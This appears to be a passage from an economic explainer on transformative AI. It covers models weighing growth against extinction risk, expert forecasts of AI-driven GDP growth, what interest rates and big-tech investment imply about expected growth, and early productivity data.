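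Averaging the two outcomes doesn't help either. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that output per person grows by 15 percent a year until 2050, a 38-fold increase, and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. If we count extinction as zero, the average is 34 times today's level, equivalent to steady growth of 14.5 percent a year. At even odds of extinction, the average still equals 12 percent annual growth. A 12 percent forecast would sound like excellent news despite those odds, and neither possible outcome would match it.

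Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made a similar point in a May 2026 speech. Import AI quotes him as saying that a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has struck "a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest". To decide how much less impressive, we need to compare the value of more output with the value of staying alive.

### How much risk growth would justify

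Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes that comparison. In his first model, society can use an advanced AI for T years. Each year raises consumption per person by g but brings a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses T to get the highest value of

e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving. In the second, c₀ is today's consumption, and u is utility, a measure of how good people's lives are, with death counted as zero. It is worth using the AI for another year as long as

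δ · v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. This follows from the roughly $10 million at which economists value preventing one death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, compared with consumption of about $40,000 a year.

AI therefore has to add more than 6 points of growth to justify each extra percentage point of annual extinction risk. AI that adds 10 points of growth would justify a risk of 1 percent a year but not 2 percent. By the same rule, Wynne and Derr's modest boost of 0.3 points for ten years would justify a total extinction risk of only about 0.5 percent.

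When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. As people get richer, they gain less from further growth and have more to lose by dying, so v rises. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, society should stop when v reaches 10:

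| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end (start = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough to produce the same increase in v.

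The same formula implies that rich and poor people would disagree about how much extinction risk from AI to accept. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone with half the average US consumption should accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. No policy could suit both, because everyone faces the same risk.

The growth rates and risks in this model are illustrative, and Jones says he made up the values for δ. He uses his second model to find the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10 percent a year or makes consumption infinite immediately, a singularity in the mathematical sense.

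| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2, because utility has an upper limit. On Jones's numbers, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it is 6 today and its limit is 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, they should risk at most a one in seven chance of losing everything to reach the limit. But ordinary growth would gradually take them towards it anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

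When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually prefer values above 1. Whether γ is 1 or 2 therefore matters more than whether growth is fast or reaches a singularity. But economists estimate γ from decisions about ordinary gains and losses, so their estimates provide little guidance about incomes 50 times as high as today's.

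Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher consumption does. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy would be 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes falling mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". Even with γ at 3, halving the death rate would make a risk of about one in four acceptable.

Giving more weight to the future makes this result much stronger. Jones lowers the model's discount rate for future welfare, which includes the death rate and the birth rate, to 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Almost all of this comes from the difference between the two discount rates. A constant stream of benefits is worth 11 times as much at 0.05 percent as at 0.55 percent, so a one-in-eleven chance of getting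 it at the lower rate is about as good as being certain of it at the higher rate. The calculation also treats a larger future population as a benefit, which someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reject. If AI doesn't lower the death rate, giving more weight to the future instead reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1 percent.

Both models leave out the option of making AI safer first. Jones notes that if waiting would reduce the risk, delay may be the best choice even when the risk is low enough to accept. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" extends Jones's paper to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a programming error in it, and with the new code, pausing is the best decision in some cases.

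### Disasters short of extinction

Leigh distinguishes extinction from the mistakes that economists usually study. Recessions end and countries rebuild after wars, but after extinction there is "no rebound, no catch-up growth". A severe catastrophe with survivors lies between these cases, and output can be just as misleading a measure of it.

If a pandemic killed 1 percent of Americans and left buildings and machines intact, output would fall by about 0.7 percent, assuming labour's weight in production is two thirds. Output per person would rise slightly because the survivors would have more capital each. But at $10 million per death, the 3.4 million deaths would represent a loss of about $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. Real pandemics also disrupt work and trade, so output would probably fall further, but it would still not reflect most of the harm.

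Rapid growth would make an enormous disaster look small on a long-run chart. If a catastrophe halved output and the economy then resumed its old growth rate, output would take 37 years to regain its earlier level at 1.9 percent growth, 5 years at 15 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. An economy that grew by 15 percent a year from 2024 but once lost half its output this way would still be 19 times its 2024 size in 2050. The chart would show a brief dip, whether the cause was a cyberattack that killed few people or a war that killed a large part of the population.

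In Jones's model, a certainty that 10 percent of people will die is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone will, because each person faces the same risk of death either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would make the risks they accept lower than those in the earlier tables. Because the model treats the two as equally bad, his estimates of what prevention is worth apply to both kinds of disaster.

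In slides from February 2026, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a 0.3 percent mortality risk from Covid. The 5 percent figure is the value of removing the 1 percent risk entirely. How much to spend also depends on how far spending would reduce the risk, which the calculation leaves out. Jones nonetheless considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, easy to justify.

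People could also survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how we could "retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever". Output might keep growing quickly after such a loss, and if the population stayed the same, output per person would grow just as quickly. Whether people were better off would depend on how much of that output they could still consume, which GDP doesn't measure.

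## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

Most people who put numbers on AI's economic effects expect growth to stay close to normal. Evidence about expectations comes from surveys and, less directly, from asset prices and company spending, which reflect decisions by people who lose money if they are wrong.

### A survey with three futures

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 people who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts".

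Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

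In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly companies would adopt AI.

| | Average chance of rapid progress | GDP growth 2045–49, slow | Moderate | Rapid | Doubling time, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 13 years |
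| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| Public | 18% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 16 years |

The growth figures are medians. When economists didn't assume any scenario, they forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49, barely above the 2.4 percent average of 2021–25. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario would make GDP in 2050 about 25 percent higher than their forecasts with no assumed scenario.

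Median forecasts can hide a small chance of extreme growth. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expects it to bring growth of 30 percent a year, but otherwise agrees with the median economist. The probability-weighted average of the three scenarios is then 6.3 percent, although the most likely outcome is still below 3 percent. About a quarter of the AI experts surveyed do forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the rapid scenario.

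The sample is small and selective. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting to correct for this changed the growth forecasts only slightly. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently.

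### Why rapid progress adds so little growth

The economists' most common explanation was that adoption takes decades, as it did with electricity and the personal computer. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts for 2045–49 show more precisely what they assume:

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
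| TFP | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.4 points |
| Labour productivity | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| GDP | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.5 points |

If capital has a weight of one third, an extra 1.4 points of TFP growth should eventually add 2.1 points to labour productivity growth, almost exactly what economists forecast. GDP growth rises by less because fewer people work. Economists expect 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress and 59 percent under slow progress, a difference that lowers annual GDP growth by about 0.3 points.

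The economists evidently don't expect a strong feedback loop, in which AI keeps speeding up the research that improves AI and everything else. With such a loop, the growth added by rapid progress should increase a lot over two decades. In the economists' forecasts, it increases only from 1.3 percentage points in 2025–29 to 1.5 points twenty years later. In the AI experts' forecasts, it increases from 1.4 to 2.7 points.

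A gain of 25 percent by 2050 is also small for AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The formula for free tasks gives the same gain if tasks that make up 40 percent of spending become free, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and nobody moves to other work. Economists must therefore expect very slow adoption, severe weak links or both. Their forecasts don't directly contradict the models in which full automation causes explosive growth, because machines don't do everything in the rapid scenario.

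Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree much more about AI's economic effects than about how good AI will get. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for 16 percent of the variation in their GDP forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham, by contrast, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will get.

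But that second figure could hardly have been large. If most respondents think rapid progress adds only a point or so to growth, giving it a 20 percent chance instead of 5 barely changes their GDP forecasts. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so respondents who assume it may have AI systems of very different ability in mind, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be about how capable the AI would be.

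### The scenarios in a budget study

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, use a similar range of growth rates to study the US federal budget. They start from the 30-year projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which already include 0.1 points a year of extra TFP growth from AI over the next decade. Their four scenarios add more:

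| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income |
| 2 | 0.5 points | none | the top fifth |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | the top fifth |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth |

The TFP figures cover private business outside farming, about three quarters of the economy. In the first scenario, GDP is 5 percent higher after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty, or half a percentage point of extra growth a year. In the fourth and most dramatic scenario, GDP would be about 28 percent higher after 25 years if the effect on GDP growth doubles along with TFP growth. That is about as much as the economists in the survey expect rapid AI progress to add, though the scenario starts from a lower baseline.

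Dynan and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and don't consider explosive growth. Even half a point of extra growth matters a great deal for government debt. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP in thirty years, and in the first scenario it would reach only 136 percent. But 30 points of that 39-point difference come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Congress has usually let most kinds of spending keep pace with the economy, so the improvement could be much smaller.

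### How such panels have done before

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the same survey in 2022 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

Superforecasters have also misjudged AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on the Karger survey, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One question isn't enough to judge a group's accuracy, but superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and skill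 at those may not carry over to AI.

The slow scenario may already underestimate AI progress. Its programming milestone is that AI can do half of all one-day freelance jobs by the end of 2030. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 while the survey was still open, had a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours. This doesn't imply human reliability on messier freelance work, so the milestone hadn't clearly been met. Still, economists gave a 39 percent chance that this scenario would best describe AI almost five years later.

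Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, was already more optimistic about AI. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Yet the two panels forecast similar growth.

Correcting for the tendency to underestimate AI progress wouldn't change the growth forecasts much. If economists gave rapid progress a 50 percent chance instead of 14 percent, and kept their growth forecast for each scenario, their average forecast for 2045–49 would rise only from 2.6 to 3.0 percent. The accuracy of their 3.5 percent forecast for the rapid scenario matters far more, and no panel has a track record of forecasting growth in a world with such capable AI.

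### What interest rates can reveal

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that investors' beliefs about AI should affect even assets with no direct connection to it, such as US Treasury bonds, because people who expect either a boom or extinction have less reason to save.

Suppose you can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to you for three reasons. You are impatient, you may be richer by then and need it less, and you may be dead. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, has to make up for all three:

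r = ρ + γ·g + δ

Here ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As in Jones's model of extinction risk, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth of 1.9 percent and no extinction risk, r is 2.9 percent. That is close to the 2.7 percent yield that Wachter and Wachter give for 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. If everyone expected growth of 15 percent, r would be 16 percent. An extinction risk of 10 percent a year would add 10 percentage points to r.

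Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, present evidence from many countries that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, and propose using these rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

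Low interest rates are strong evidence against the certainty of extinction or a growth boom before bonds mature, but much weaker evidence against a moderate probability of either. A bond's price averages over possible futures, so those in which its payment would be nearly worthless lower the price without determining it. The bonds considered here make a single payment, at maturity. If there is a probability p that everyone dies before a bond matures in T years, its yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T. The table also shows the effect of a boom in which growth is 15 percent a year from now on, assuming γ is 1.

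| Probability | Boom, 10-year yield | Boom, 30-year yield | Extinction within 30 years, 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.7 points | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 50% | +4.3 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| 90% | +10.0 | +7.0 | +7.7 |

A yield of 2.7 percent suggests that investors don't think a boom has already begun or that extinction within 30 years is likely. But a 10 percent chance of either would raise the yield by less than half a percentage point, and changes in monetary policy or government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small.

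*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) tries to separate AI from these other influences by examining short periods around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. According to the formula, investors must have lowered their estimates of growth, extinction risk or both, perhaps because they had expected more from the new models. But other news also moves yields over several weeks, and there were few major releases in those two years, so the result doesn't show that investors had dismissed transformative AI.

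The beliefs may also be too rare to affect prices. Someone who expects a boom in ten years can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays off only when other investors agree, and it may lose money for years first. People who expect extinction can't collect on any bet that it will happen. A few thousand well-informed people could be right about AI without noticeably moving the market for US government debt.

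Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions whether people save less when they expect growth. Growth brings new and better products as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar could buy a cure for ageing in 2045, people might save more for 2045, and interest rates could fall.

Uncertainty also weakens the signal. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI has become nearly all of output and consumption has a 4 percent chance each year of almost doubling. These jumps add about 3.7 points to average growth. Yet with the degree of risk aversion they use for their main results, the safe interest rate rises by only half a point, because people keep buying bonds in case the jump doesn't come. Stocks do well mainly if there is a jump, so the extra return that investors demand for holding them rises by about 3 points. Faster growth would also make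 government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield on US bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

CBO assumes a stronger effect, with interest rates rising roughly one percentage point for each extra point of TFP growth. Dynan and colleagues note that foreign capital could hold rates down, while heavy investment in computing and power plants could push them up. Without agreement on how much rates respond to growth, it is hard to infer from rates how much growth investors expect.

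### Growth inferred from AI investment

The largest technology companies are spending so much on AI that they must expect a large payoff. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor m, the company wants m times as much capital. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that investment only replaced what wore out, their capital was worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 then has to cover one year's wear on the old capital, the expansion to m times that amount, and three years' wear on the larger stock:

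total investment = 620 · (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 · 0.25 · m)

Actual and projected investment for those years is $2,452 billion, which gives an m of 2.7. The AI sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 percent to GDP.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. AI adds 5 percent to GDP by 2030 with no further boom, 20 percent with one, and 58 percent with two, which they call the "singularity" scenario. (Their introduction gives about 40 percent for this last case, probably because they confused it with AI's share of output, which is 39 percent.) Output stays finite in this scenario, and the 58 percent gain, spread over seven years, is 6.8 percent a year on top of other growth.

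Only the first boom comes from investment data. The later ones are assumptions, and because each is as large as the first, any error in m compounds. To show how much, the table recalculates the scenarios with AI's initial share of output multiplied by the growth in its size:

| Assumption | Size of each boom (m) | No further boom | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.7 | +5% | +19% | +57% |
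| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 | +5% | +28% | +128% |
| A third of the investment in 2024–27 is a mistake | 1.9 | +3% | +9% | +19% |

The second row assumes that the companies keep spending the same amount on other things, such as warehouses. The third is a mild version of the main objection to the method, that investment shows what managers believe and not whether they are right. The companies may be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s. Each may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which can't be true of all five. Calculated for single companies, m is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, so either the companies' prospects differ enormously or some of them are misjudging the market. No company had issued formal plans for 2027, so the figure for that year, which is almost half of the total investment, is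 an estimate.

The paper's long-run growth rate of about 7 percent a year has even weaker support. It comes from share prices. The return on US stocks is the dividend yield plus dividend growth. If investors require 8 percent after inflation and the dividend yield is about 1 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. But the 8 percent is partly an assumption, and the dividend yield leaves out share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders. If total payouts were 3 percent of share prices, the same calculation would give growth of 5 percent.

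Even with no further boom, the investment method produces an estimate far above the lowest ones from task models, but its evidence is the companies' own optimism.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI investment already contributes to GDP, even if the data centers turn out not to be useful. US real GDP in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier, and AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that growth, or about 0.4 percentage points, according to figures from Pantheon Macroeconomics that Wachter and Wachter cite. Without AI investment, corporate investment in equipment would have fallen.

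This contribution depends on how much investment rises, not on its level. AI infrastructure spending by the five companies equaled 1.2 percent of US GDP in 2025 and would reach 2.4 percent in 2026 under their forecasts. If they spent all of it on American products, the increase would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth in 2026. If spending then stayed at the same level, it would add nothing to growth in 2027, and if it halved, it would subtract about 1.2 points. The actual effects are smaller because part of the spending takes place abroad and many of the chips are imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

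Growth from using AI should show up in productivity instead. Here are recent US figures from Karger and colleagues, next to the economists' median forecasts for 2025–29:

| Average growth per year | Actual, 2021–25 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| TFP | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Productivity growth over the five years through 2025 averaged about what economists expect if AI progress is slow. But that period includes the recovery from the pandemic, and a five-year average would hide a speed-up that began near the end.

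AI also had little opportunity to raise productivity by then. Karger and colleagues estimate that people used generative AI in only about 3 percent of working hours in 2024. Even if it made those hours 30 percent more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by only about 1 percent in total. Economists expect people to use it in 8 percent of working hours by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and in 24 percent if it progresses rapidly.

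Companies that adopt AI also spend time retraining staff and reorganising work. One economist in the survey pointed out that national accounts don't count this as investment, so productivity can look worse at first and improve later. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the effect of extra capital, so it should eventually show how much growth comes from using AI rather than building it. If companies are getting real value from AI, TFP should keep rising faster than before even after spending on data centers levels off.
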